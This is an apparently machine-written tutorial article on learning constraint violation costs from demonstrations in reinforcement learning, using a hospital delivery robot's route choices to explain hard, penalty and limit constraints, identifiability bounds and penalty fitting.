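# Learning constraint violation costs from demonstrations

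## What is a constraint violation cost, and what does it mean to learn one?

A constraint violation cost measures how bad it is to break a given rule by a given amount, in a unit the task already uses, such as minutes, money or steps. If a courier will drive at most ten extra minutes to stay out of a residential street, the violation cost of using that street is ten minutes. Learning such costs from demonstrations means inferring them by watching somebody who knows the rules do the task.

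The subject belongs to robotics and to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by maximizing a numerical reward. Researchers study it because people follow many rules that nobody has written down, some of which are very hard to write down. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of the gap a driver leaves when merging onto a highway. The right gap is smaller in slow, dense traffic and larger in bad weather, and experienced drivers get it about right without a formula.

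### A robot in a hospital

Take a delivery robot that carries medicine from a hospital's pharmacy to a ward. The floor is a grid of cells, and each step from one cell to the next costs 1. That step cost is the only thing the designers specified. Three routes lead to the ward:

- the wet route, 6 steps, which crosses one cell of freshly mopped floor;
- the quiet route, 8 steps, which crosses one cell of a ward where patients are asleep;
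- the clear route, 10 steps, which goes around both.

The staff keep machines off wet floors and out of the quiet ward, but neither rule is in the software. A porter who knows both rules steers the robot by remote control for a few weeks, and the logged trips consistently follow the clear route, which is four steps longer than the shortest one. Step count alone can't explain this choice, so the learner must infer what kept the porter off the shorter routes and, if possible, how much it mattered.

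### Decision processes with and without constraints

The usual model for a task like this is a *Markov decision process*. It has states (which cell the robot occupies), actions (which way to move), probabilities for where each action leads, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the robot got there. In symbols it is a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \gamma, \mu_0)$, where $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $r(s,a)$ is the reward, $\mu_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. (Hospital trips are short, so set $\gamma = 1$.)

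A *trajectory* is one run from start to finish, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, and it earns

$$R(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t).$$

The rewards for the wet, quiet and clear routes are −6, −8 and −10. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

The reward $r$ here is the *nominal reward*, the known objective of the task before any constraint is added. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives two sources for it. It can be a generic goal, such as reaching the destination quickly, or it can be learned from earlier behaviour. Scobee and Sastry learned a nominal reward from people walking through an empty space, then used it to detect an obstacle from the way people walked later.

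A *constrained* Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions $c_i(s,a)$, each with a limit $\epsilon_i$, and asks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon_i \;\text{ for every } i.$$

This framework predates the interest in learning from demonstrations. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book. Its publisher, Routledge, describes it as covering a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput.

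The terms "cost" and "violation cost" are easy to confuse. The cost $c_i$ counts breaches in the constraint's own units. For the robot, $c_{\text{wet}}$ is 1 on a wet cell and 0 everywhere else. The *violation cost*, written $w$, is the penalty for one such breach, measured in units of nominal reward. In the robot's case, it is the number of steps that one wet cell is worth.

### One rule, three meanings

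The instruction "Keep off the wet floor" has three possible meanings for the robot. We assume for now that the quiet ward is locked, so only the wet route and the clear route remain.

As a **hard constraint**, the rule forbids wet cells outright, and the robot goes around them however long the detour. This amounts to setting $\epsilon = 0$ in the formula above, because a wet-cell count cannot be negative, so its average is zero only if every possible trip has a count of zero. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) expresses the same idea by requiring $c(s_t,a_t) \le 0$ at every time step with probability 1. Both formulations forbid one wet cell as strictly as twenty, so the size of a breach doesn't matter.

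As a **penalty constraint**, the rule has a price. The robot maximizes

$$R(\tau) - \sum_i w_i\, n_i(\tau),$$

where $n_i(\tau)$ is the amount by which trajectory $\tau$ breaks rule $i$. At a price of 3 the wet route costs 6 + 3 = 9 and beats the clear route's 10, so the robot gets its wheels wet. At a price of 5 it costs 11, and the robot goes around. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, set up their test grids this way: an ordinary move costs 4 and breaking a constraint costs 50, so a breach is worth twelve and a half moves.

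As a **limit constraint**, the rule caps the average. If the limit is a quarter of a wet cell per trip, the best policy takes the wet route on one trip in four and the clear route otherwise, for an average of 9 steps. Some trips break the rule completely, but the average still complies. Each further crossing that the limit allows would save four steps. This saving per crossing is the constraint's *multiplier*, and here the length of the detour determines it. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an energy budget of 3 units, which may apply to every trajectory or only to the average across trajectories. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separately lists the stricter version, in which each run must stay within the budget with probability 1.

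With the right numbers, the hard rule and the penalty produce identical behaviour on one floor plan. They part when the floor plan changes:

| The wet-floor rule as | Clear route takes 10 steps | Clear route takes 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | goes around | goes around |
| Penalty of 5 per cell | goes around (10 against 11) | crosses (11 against 12) |
| Limit of 0.25 cells per trip | crosses on one trip in four | crosses on one trip in four |

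Liu and colleagues describe a similar case with two paths, worth 10 and 9. The demonstrator always takes the second. A learner can explain this by either a ban on some state along the first path or a penalty slightly larger than 1 for entering that state. If the second path becomes a little worse, an agent that learned the ban still takes it, but an agent that learned the penalty switches to the first.

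Papers use the word "soft" for both of the last two rows of the table, which is confusing because two papers with "soft constraints" in the title can be estimating different quantities. Glazier and colleagues mean a penalty, while Gaurav and colleagues mean a limit on the average. Gaurav and colleagues say explicitly that the graded constraints in the Glazier line of work are not the soft constraints of constrained decision processes.

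In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) argue that a learner should assume constraints are hard. An autonomous car must not collide, they say, so a penalty for collisions is the wrong thing to learn. They also argue that once a constraint is a penalty inside the reward, an observer cannot easily tell whether the demonstrator moved to avoid the penalty or to do better on the task itself. That makes it hard to carry the constraint over to a task with a different objective.

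One reply comes from everyday driving. Glazier and colleagues open with a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency, and a learner that treats speeding as strictly forbidden would misdescribe that driver. The second reply, from Gaurav and colleagues, is that when outcomes are random, the probability of a violation can rarely be reduced to zero. If one in ten of a robot's moves goes astray, as in the Glazier grids, then a corridor beside the puddle carries some chance of entering it, so a strict ban on wet cells rules out the corridor too. The car example doesn't really answer either point, because it shows that some rules deserve a very high violation cost, perhaps an infinite one, and most rules people follow are not like that.

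### How a demonstrator chooses

To get from behaviour back to costs, a learner needs some theory of how costs produce behaviour. "The demonstrator always takes the best option" is too brittle, because a single careless trip would refute every hypothesis. The usual substitute is the *noisy-choice model*, also known as Boltzmann or maximum-entropy choice:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta R(\tau')}}.$$

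The sum runs over every available trajectory. The *rationality coefficient* $\beta$ sets how strongly the porter favors trajectories with higher value. At $\beta = 0$ the porter picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows the porter approaches a perfect optimizer. (Gaurav and colleagues instead use $\beta$ for the limit of a constraint.) With all three routes open and $\beta = 1$, nominal rewards of −6, −8 and −10 give probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%.

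Why an exponential? One argument is about modesty. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) asks for the most random distribution that still reaches a given level of average reward, and this formula is the answer, with one value of $\beta$ for each level. Another argument starts from axioms. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, requires that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values, whatever else is on the menu. With three options, the odds of the first against the third must equal the odds of the first against the second times the odds of the second against the third. Differences in value add up along that chain while odds multiply, and if better options must also be likelier, only an exponential turns the one into the other. (Pitis offers this as a standard for how an agent ought to choose, which is a different matter from how porters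 do.)

People do break the axiom when choosing routes. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) reports a browser study in which participants picked a path around an obstacle. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw the same map with two more paths on the right, close copies of the one already there. Under the noisy-choice model, which treats each copy as a separate alternative, the left share should have fallen to 23%, but it fell only to 41%.

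The error biases the inferred costs. Suppose there are four nearly identical ways across the mopped floor, which the porter treats as one option but the model counts as four. The model then predicts too many wet trips, so fitting it to the observed trips overestimates the porter's aversion. At $\beta = 1$, the inferred cost of a wet cell is too high by $\ln 4$, or about 1.4 steps.

The probabilities also depend on whether the formula applies to whole trajectories or to one action at a time. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of three equally good paths, two of which share their first move. Each path has a probability of one third if the formula applies to whole paths, but if it applies to each action, the path with its own first move has a probability of one half and the other two have one quarter each.

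### Two inverse problems

Ordinary planning starts from a reward and finds behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from a set $D$ of demonstrated trajectories and a decision process whose reward is unknown, and finds the reward function that best explains $D$. *Inverse constraint learning* (ICL) takes the nominal reward as given and looks for the constraints under which solving the constrained problem reproduces $D$. Many papers call ICL inverse constrained reinforcement learning.

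ICL fixes the nominal reward because, as Gaurav and colleagues note, if both the reward and the constraints were unknown, nobody could tell whether a demonstrator took a detour to obey a rule, to pursue a goal, or both. Even with the reward fixed, many different constraints can fit the same behaviour.

In the hospital log, the porter always takes the clear route, although the nominal reward alone gives it a probability of about 2%. Forbidding wet cells removes the wet route from the sum, which raises the clear route's probability to 12%. Forbidding the quiet ward as well raises it to 100%. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm works the same way, adding constraints one by one and each time choosing the one that eliminates the most predicted probability without ruling out any trajectory in the log. One careless trip across the wet floor would therefore stop it from learning the wet-floor rule.

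A learner of penalties keeps all three routes in the sum and adjusts the prices, choosing $w$ to make the log as probable as possible under

$$P(\tau \mid w) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\Big[R(\tau) - \sum_i w_i\, n_i(\tau)\Big]\Big).$$

Violation costs of 5 for a wet cell and 3 for a quiet cell raise the probability of the clear route to 58%. Costs of 10 for each raise it above 99%. Demonstrations with no violations therefore fit better as the costs increase, so they set no upper limit on the costs.

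### A short history

Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse problem for control systems in 1964: given a control law, find what it optimizes. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the problem to Markov decision processes and found that its central difficulty is that many rewards make the same behaviour optimal, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. Ziebart and colleagues handled this ambiguity with the noisy-choice model and tested it on 100,000 miles of taxi driving around Pittsburgh. Their program expressed the drivers' preferences as a number of seconds for each kind of turn and for a mile of each kind of road, which is very close to a table of violation costs. Researchers began to target constraints directly around 2018, when Chou and colleagues reasoned that any trajectory with a lower cost than the expert's must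 break some rule the learner doesn't know about. Scobee and Sastry made that idea probabilistic, and by 2022 there were methods for learning penalties and limits. Yes-or-no constraints have remained common, though. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, separate the differing preferences of several demonstrators from the rules they share, which take the form of a set of forbidden states. Zhang and colleagues, who learn from safe demonstrations alone by generating the tempting trajectories in a learned model, also recover a boundary between what is allowed and what is forbidden.

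### When no clear route is left

Suppose a burst pipe closes the clear route. The medicine still has to arrive, and both of the remaining routes break a rule.

While the clear route was open, the robot needed only a list of forbidden cells. It could take the shortest route that avoided them, and nobody had to decide whether a wet floor is worse than a woken patient. With that route closed, the list rules out both remaining routes and gives no way to rank them. The noisy-choice formula also fails, because every term in its denominator is now zero. Scobee and Sastry use the term "empty states" for states where the constraints leave an agent no permitted action, and they declare any trajectory that visits one invalid. That is reasonable for explaining the behaviour of people who never entered such a state, but it doesn't help a robot already in one decide what to do.

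A limit on how often each rule may be broken doesn't work either. If each of the two rules may be broken on one trip in four, but every trip must now break one of them, no policy can stay within both limits.

If the robot knows the violation costs, it can choose between the routes. The wet route costs $6 + w_{\text{wet}}$ and the quiet route $8 + w_{\text{quiet}}$, so the robot should cross the wet floor whenever $w_{\text{wet}}$ is less than $w_{\text{quiet}} + 2$. But even if the porter never made a mistake, we can infer from the porter's log only that a wet cell costs at least 4 steps and a quiet one at least 2. Costs of 5 for wet and 10 for quiet fit the log, and so do costs of 10 and 3, but the first pair sends the robot over the wet floor and the second sends it past the sleeping patients.

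## How much does avoiding a state reveal about how bad it is?

When the porter steers the robot around a wet cell, we learn only that the cell is at least as bad as the detour, which gives a lower bound on the violation cost. Steering straight through gives only an upper bound, because it shows that the cell is no worse than the detour would have been.

Assume here that the porter never errs, so every trip has the lowest available total of steps and violation costs. (Real porters slip, and an accidental breach gives no upper bound at all.)

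### Lower bounds from detours, upper bounds from breaches

Suppose the porter chose trajectory $\tau^*$ when $\tau$ was also available. Since $\tau^*$ was at least as good,

$$R(\tau^*) - w\,n(\tau^*) \;\ge\; R(\tau) - w\,n(\tau), \qquad\text{so}\qquad w\,\big[n(\tau) - n(\tau^*)\big] \;\ge\; R(\tau) - R(\tau^*).$$

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the nominal reward the porter gave up. If $\tau$ breaks the rule more often than $\tau^*$, the bracket is positive, and dividing by it gives a lower bound on $w$. If $\tau$ breaks the rule less often, the bracket is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality and gives an upper bound. If both break it equally often, $w$ drops out and the inequality does not bound it.

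The porter's log gave lower bounds of 4 steps for a wet cell and 2 for a quiet one. Now add two trips from elsewhere in the hospital:

| Choice the porter faced | What the porter did | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 4 extra steps, or one wet cell | went around | $w_{\text{wet}} \ge 4$ |
| 9 extra steps, or one wet cell | crossed | $w_{\text{wet}} \le 9$ |
| 10 extra steps, or one quiet cell | went around | $w_{\text{quiet}} \ge 10$ |

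A wet cell costs between 4 and 9 steps and a quiet cell at least 10, so one wet cell is less bad than one quiet cell, even though the porter never had to choose between them. After the burst pipe, the robot should cross the wet floor, because the wet route costs between 10 and 15 steps (6 steps plus 4 to 9 for the wet cell) and the quiet route costs at least 18.

But suppose the water has spread and the wet route now crosses three wet cells. Together they cost between 12 and 27 steps, while the quiet cell costs at least 10, so either route could be worse. Costs of 5 for a wet cell and 20 for a quiet one fit all three trips and favor the wet route, but costs of 9 and 12 also fit and favor the quiet route. A single 30-step detour around a quiet cell would show that the wet route is better, because it would put the quiet cell's cost above 27.

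Multiplying by three assumes that each wet cell does the same harm, but a second puddle may do little further harm once the wheels are wet. If we assume only that three wet cells are at least as bad as one, the lower bound falls from 12 to 4 and there is no upper bound.

If the porter never breaks a rule, the log can't show which of two rules matters more. Raising a violation cost makes the untaken shortcuts worse but doesn't change the cost of the porter's own trips, so the log still fits. We can therefore start from any costs that fit and raise the wet cost above the quiet cost, or the other way round. The log can show that one rule matters less than another only if the porter broke the less important rule at least once.

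Ranking the rules by their lower bounds instead would be misleading, because those bounds depend on the building as much as on the porter. If the longest detour around a ward adds two steps, seeing the porter take it shows only that the porter will walk at least two extra steps for the patients' sake.

### Larger penalties leave no trace

In optimization, the same fact appears as the theory of *exact penalties*. There the question is how large a penalty must be before it can replace a constraint without changing the solution. If $\tau^*$ is the best route that breaks no rule, and there are finitely many routes, the penalty works once

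$$w \;>\; \max_{\tau:\, n(\tau) > 0} \frac{R(\tau) - R(\tau^*)}{n(\tau)}.$$

When only the wet and clear routes are open, the threshold is $(-6 + 10)/1 = 4$ steps. This equals both the lower bound we got from the porter's detour and the multiplier of the corresponding limit constraint.

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that, in continuous problems, every penalty coefficient above the multiplier gives exactly the solutions of the constrained problem if the objective is concave, the constraint is convex, and some option stays strictly below the constraint's limit. (A strict ban on wet cells fails the last condition, since a count cannot go below zero, but the formula for finitely many routes covers that case.) *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states a similar theorem for coefficients at or above the largest multiplier.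 That range is slightly too wide, because with a coefficient of exactly 4, the wet and clear routes both have a total cost of 10, and the robot might take either.

Wet-cell costs of 5, 50 and 5 million all produce the same trips. An engineer training a robot can therefore use any large enough number, but an observer can't tell from the trips which cost produced them. The more faithfully the porter complies, the less the observer can learn about how much each rule matters.

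If the learner uses the lowest cost that explains why the porter avoided each shortcut, every shortcut has the same total cost as the route the porter took. The shortcuts therefore tie when that route is closed. In the original log, the lowest costs are 4 for a wet cell and 2 for a quiet one, so the wet route costs 6 + 4 and the quiet route 8 + 2. The learner has to add a margin to break the tie, and the choice of route then depends on that margin. Adding 10% to each cell's cost gives totals of 10.4 for the wet route and 10.2 for the quiet one, so the robot goes past the sleeping patients only because of how the margin was set.

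Penalties that grow smoothly from zero behave differently. *CSPO* (2026) notes that a quadratic penalty typically reproduces the constrained solution only as its coefficient goes to infinity, because a very small breach incurs almost no penalty. Suppose the porter should keep the robot a meter away from the beds. Cutting $x$ meters into that gap saves $4x$ steps and incurs a penalty of $w x^2$. The best choice is $x = 2/w$, which is above zero for any finite $w$. If the porter cuts in by 0.2 meters, $w$ is exactly 10. So we can learn much more about the penalty from a rule people break slightly than from one they keep, provided we know the penalty's shape. I can't see how we could infer that shape from a log of identical 0.2-meter cuts.

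### The set of costs that fit

If several costs fit the behaviour, a learner can describe all of them instead of choosing one. In inverse reinforcement learning, *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines the *feasible set* as all the rewards the expert may be optimizing, given the expert's policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) recommends describing this ambiguity under stated assumptions, rather than following the usual practice of adding assumptions until only one reward fits.

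Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, work out the feasible set for constraints. They sort the actions in each state into three groups:

- actions the expert takes, whose expected cost must equal the expert's own;
- untaken actions that would have earned more reward, which must cost more than the expert's, since otherwise the expert would have taken them;
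- untaken actions that would have earned no more reward, which need no extra cost.

For a hard constraint, the inferred cost of a tempting action is the extra reward it offered, multiplied by any positive number. The wet shortcut saves 4 steps, so its cost could be any positive number. These costs mark an action as forbidden but don't measure how bad it is, so we can't infer even a lower bound on severity from the length of the detour.

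If the learner looks for penalties, avoidance again gives a lower bound. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies "reward corrections", changes to the known reward that make the expert's policy optimal. The correction on a path the expert turned down must be a penalty at least as large as the extra reward that path offered.

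Both papers prove bounds on how many samples a learner needs to estimate its feasible set to a given accuracy. In the 2025 comparison, the bound for costs is larger than the bound for corrections by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at a discount factor of 0.99. These guarantees concern how accurately the learner locates the edges of the set, and a thousand more demonstrations of walking around the same puddle would not make the set smaller. Like Scobee and Sastry's method, the 2024 analysis leaves out states where every action breaks a constraint.

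A feasible set can still support decisions. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, check a state by assuming it is safe and testing whether any constraint still fits the demonstrations, then repeating the test assuming it is unsafe. If only one assumption fits, the state's status is guaranteed. If both fit, the answer is "unsure". The same test works for the robot's routes. With one wet cell, every pair of costs that fits the three trips gives the wet route a total cost no higher than the quiet route's. With three wet cells, some of the pairs that fit give the wet route a higher total cost and others don't, so the robot's answer should be "unsure".

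### A penalty or a preference?

All these bounds assume that we know the nominal reward. Suppose the porter also values the view from the clear route's windows at $v$ steps. The 4-step detour then shows only that $w_{\text{wet}} + v \ge 4$. If the view is worth 4 steps, the porter may not mind wet floors at all.

To avoid this confusion, Chou and colleagues assumed in 2018 that the task objective is known. The assumption removes the ambiguity, but any error in the objective carries over to the estimated costs. Suppose the medicine was urgent on the trip where the porter crossed a wet cell to save 9 steps, and each step mattered twice as much as usual. The porter then avoided a delay worth 18 ordinary steps, so the upper bound on the cost of a wet cell rises from 9 to 18. A wet cell now costs between 4 and 18 steps and a quiet cell at least 10, so we no longer know which is worse.

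Behaviour in a single setting also cannot show that a constraint exists. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a policy that is optimal under limit constraints is also optimal for an unconstrained agent whose reward is the original reward minus the multiplier times the cost. The paper warns against learning only this modified reward, because it may fail when the constraints or the dynamics change.

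Avoidance reveals even less when several constraints are unknown. If a shortcut crosses one wet cell and one quiet cell and saves 12 steps, avoiding it shows only that the two costs add up to at least 12. For this reason, Gaurav and colleagues learn a single constraint with a known reward. They say that going beyond this would require specifying a preference among the combinations that fit the demonstrations.

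Other approaches make weaker assumptions. The 2020 method of Chou, Ozay and Berenson can recover the task objective and the constraint together, if the objective belongs to a known family with a few unknown parameters. This avoids assuming a specific number, but the chosen family may be wrong. Another option is to watch the porter when the floor is dry. If the porter walks one extra step for the windows but never more than two, the view is worth at most 2 steps, and a wet cell must cost at least 4 − 2 = 2. This requires extra data and assumes that the porter's preference for windows doesn't depend on the state of the floor.

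Limit constraints have a further ambiguity of scale. Counting each wet cell as 1 and allowing 0.25 per trip permits the same policies as counting it as 100 and allowing 25. The multiplier drops from 4 steps to 0.04, but the multiplier times the cost is 4 steps either way. The learning objective in the survey by Liu and colleagues likewise contains the multiplier and the cost only as a product, apart from a term for the limit. Fixing the unit by convention removes the ambiguity and has no drawback when there is only one rule. If there are two, comparing the learned cost functions directly is meaningless, and only the products are in the same units. Zhang and colleagues cap their multipliers at a value chosen in advance, which is harmless for drawing a boundary but would make them unsuitable for comparing severity. Penalties avoid the problem, as Glazier and colleagues note, because a learner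 that estimates them against a known nominal reward gets them in that reward's units.

### Which part of the shortcut was bad?

Avoiding a route shows that something on it was worth avoiding, but a long route may contain many candidates. Chou and colleagues measured how much demonstrations narrow the possibilities in 2018, using a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstrations, there are $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) possible forbidden sets. Four demonstrations cut the number to 256 if the learner uses only the fact that the visited cells are safe, and to 3 if it also uses the fact that every route the demonstrator would have preferred must enter a forbidden cell.

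No further demonstration can distinguish between those three, because they differ only over two cells, and no task on the grid has a lower-cost route that passes through just one of those cells. If we were estimating penalties, we would know a lower bound on the sum of the two cells' penalties but nothing about either penalty alone.

The same reasoning limits what a learner can infer about a large forbidden area. To prove that a particular cell is forbidden, the learner needs a lower-cost route on which no other cell could be forbidden. A route into the middle of a flooded hall has to cross the edge of the flood first, and the edge is enough to explain why the porter stayed out. Chou and colleagues prove that the states a learner can be certain about lie in the outermost shell of the forbidden region, which is no thicker than the distance the system can move in one time step. In continuous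 time, the shell shrinks to the boundary.

A learner can get around this by assuming that all wet cells have the same violation cost. It can then estimate the cost of every puddle in the hospital from one informative trip. The assumption fails if the water in the middle of the hall is deep enough to reach the robot's motors.

An avoided state is sometimes harmless. Suppose a dry ramp leads down to a wet floor. A heavily loaded robot can't stop on the ramp, so the demonstrator avoids it, and a learner concludes that ramps are forbidden. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show in theory and in experiments that inverse constraint learning recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, a larger set than the states where failure has already happened. The difference in size depends on how the demonstrator's robot moves.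 Treating the learned set as the rule is safe if a new robot brakes exactly like the old one, but a robot with better brakes would avoid the ramp unnecessarily.

### Places no sensible route goes

Many cells are missing from the log only because they are out of the way. Glazier and colleagues describe a block of forbidden states in the upper left of a grid, where no reasonable path passes. No learner could discover from demonstrations that those states are forbidden, so the paper reports false positives (inferred constraints that don't exist) but not false negatives (real constraints the method misses).

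In the grid experiments by Yue, Li and Liu, the learned policies came to match the expert's performance in all four test worlds. In two of them, the learned constraints never fully matched the true ones, because some of the true constraints had no influence on what the expert did. Matching the expert's behaviour therefore doesn't show that a learner has found all the constraints.

The usual remedy is to assume the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations. This gives a definite answer, but it treats every unexplored place as unconstrained. Suppose there is a fourth route to the ward, 16 steps long, through the operating theatres. The porter never used it, but had no reason to, because the clear route took only 10 steps. The inequality gives $w_{\text{theatre}} \ge 10 - 16 = -6$, which adds no information because the cost cannot be negative.

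If the clear route is closed and the wet route crosses three wet cells, the wet and quiet routes each cost at least 18. A learner that assigns no cost to the theatres estimates the fourth route at 16, so it sends the robot through them. The opposite default is to forbid every cell that the demonstrations never visited. Liu and colleagues call this a trivial solution because it explains any log. It would keep the robot out of the theatres, but with the clear route closed, the robot would have no permitted way to deliver the medicine.

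## How are penalties estimated when violations count against the reward?

A learner can estimate a penalty by comparing how often its model predicts the demonstrator will break a rule with how often the demonstrator breaks it. If the model predicts more violations than the demonstrations contain, the penalty is too low. This method builds on an earlier one that learns only a list of forbidden states, and uses most of the same mathematics.

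### Adding one ban at a time

Scobee and Sastry look for the set of bans $C$ that makes the demonstrations most probable. For $N$ independent trips that all respect $C$, the noisy-choice model with $\beta = 1$ gives

$$P(D \mid C) = \frac{\prod_{\tau \in D} e^{R(\tau)}}{Z(C)^N}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau \text{ allowed by } C} e^{R(\tau)}.$$

If any trip breaks a ban in $C$, the likelihood is zero. Otherwise, the numerator doesn't depend on $C$, so a ban can raise the likelihood only by removing terms from $Z(C)$. The gain is larger when the removed routes were more probable.

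In the hospital, banning wet cells divides $Z$ by 7.5, while banning quiet cells divides it by only 1.13, so the algorithm bans wet cells first. Banning quiet cells then divides the remaining $Z$ by 8.4, although the porter's attitude to sleeping patients hasn't changed. These factors measure how attractive a shortcut is among the routes still open. They would be the same whether the porter minded wet floors slightly or enormously, so we can't infer how serious each rule is from the factors or the order of the bans.

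Scobee and Sastry ban only one state, action or feature (such as "wet") at each step, to avoid the trivial solution of banning every cell the porter never visited. Finding the best combination of bans is computationally hard, but they prove that after $i$ bans the greedy search has removed at least $1 - ((i-1)/i)^i$ of the probability that the best $i$ bans would have removed. This bound is three quarters for two bans and never falls below 63%.

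The search stops when the next ban would barely reduce the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the predicted mix of trajectories is from the demonstrated one. In the hospital, the two bans reduce it by about 2.0 and 2.1. Banning the operating theatres, with their 16-step route, would reduce it by only 0.0025. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry use in their main examples, the search would stop without banning the theatres.

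They tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It found constraints of all three kinds but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move nobody heading for the bottom-right corner would make. In their obstacle test, with 16 volunteers, it also inferred three constraints that didn't exist.

Later work kept the yes-or-no output but changed the search. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaces the one-by-one search with a constraint function learned from sampled trajectories. Shah and colleagues keep the greedy search but drop the assumption that all demonstrators share one known reward. Their program repeatedly sorts unlabelled trajectories into groups, fits terrain preferences to each group, and adds bans that every group respects. On a 6-by-6 grid, with ten trajectories from a simulated demonstrator that prefers grass and ten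 from one that prefers rock, it found the forbidden water cells but also banned some ordinary cells that neither demonstrator had visited.

### From bans to prices

Glazier and colleagues developed MESC-IRL ("max entropy inverse soft-constraint" IRL) to learn penalties instead of bans. They introduced it in Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, and tested it further in the 2022 paper.

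They start with two reward functions. The nominal reward $R^N$ is known, and the constrained reward $R^C$ is the one the demonstrator acts on. The difference between them is the *residual reward*,

$$R^R = R^N - R^C,$$

which is the penalty for each move. (The name is a little misleading, since a larger residual reward is worse.)

The penalty is a weighted sum of features. In the 9-by-9 grids, each move has 92 features, of which 81 identify the cell, 8 give the direction of travel and 3 give the cell's colour. A single fit can therefore penalize a particular cell, a direction of travel, or all cells of one colour, such as blue. Because all the rewards are linear in these features, the penalty weights are the nominal weights minus the constrained ones.

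Overlapping features can divide a penalty arbitrarily. Suppose the hospital's only wet cell has one feature for "wet" and another for "cell 17". The log can't separate them, because they always occur together. A fit that starts both weights at zero adjusts them equally, so each ends up with half of the penalty. If the full penalty is 5.7 steps and the puddle moves to another cell, the robot applies only 2.85 steps there and will cross to save 4. Seeing the porter avoid puddles in several places would shift more of the penalty onto "wet". (Glazier and colleagues do reuse weights on new grids, but that tests a different question.)

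### Taking one step of the fit

Let $n_i(\tau)$ again be the amount by which a trajectory breaks rule $i$. With $\beta = 1$, the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

$$\ell(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\tau \in D}\Big[R(\tau) - \sum_i w_i\, n_i(\tau)\Big] - \log Z(w),$$

where $Z(w)$ now sums over every route, with penalties included. Differentiating with respect to one penalty gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i} = \mathbb{E}_w[n_i] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\tau \in D} n_i(\tau).$$

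The first term is the model's expected number of breaches per trip at the current penalties, and the second is the number in the log. Their difference is the gradient, and the program repeatedly moves each penalty slightly in its direction.

In the original log, the porter always uses the clear route. When both penalties are zero, the model predicts an average of 0.87 wet cells and 0.12 quiet cells per trip. The log contains none of either, so the gradient is (0.87, 0.12). With a step size of 5, the first update sets the penalties to 4.3 for a wet cell and 0.6 for a quiet one.

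| | Wet penalty | Quiet penalty | Wet route | Quiet route | Clear route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| After one step | 4.3 | 0.6 | 12% | 71% | 17% |
| After two steps | 4.9 | 4.1 | 26% | 8% | 66% |

After one step, the model predicts that the porter will go past the sleeping patients, since that route still has a low penalty. The second step corrects this by raising the quiet penalty. Some of the predicted trips then go back over the wet floor, so the third step raises the wet penalty again.

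The fit never settles, because the log has no breaches and the model's expected number of breaches is always above zero. The size of the penalties therefore depends on when the program stops. They are about 12.5 and 10.5 after 1,000 iterations, and about 19.4 and 17.4 after a million. They differ by 2 because the wet shortcut saves 4 steps and the quiet one saves 2. If the clear route now closes, the other two tie at a total cost of 18.5 under the penalties from 1,000 iterations. They also tied under the lowest costs that fit the log.

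Breaches make the estimates finite. Suppose that in 100 trips the porter takes the clear route 80 times, the wet route 15 times and the quiet route 5 times. The gradient is zero when the model predicts the same proportions, so

$$w_{\text{wet}} = 4 + \ln\tfrac{80}{15} \approx 5.7, \qquad w_{\text{quiet}} = 2 + \ln\tfrac{80}{5} \approx 4.8.$$

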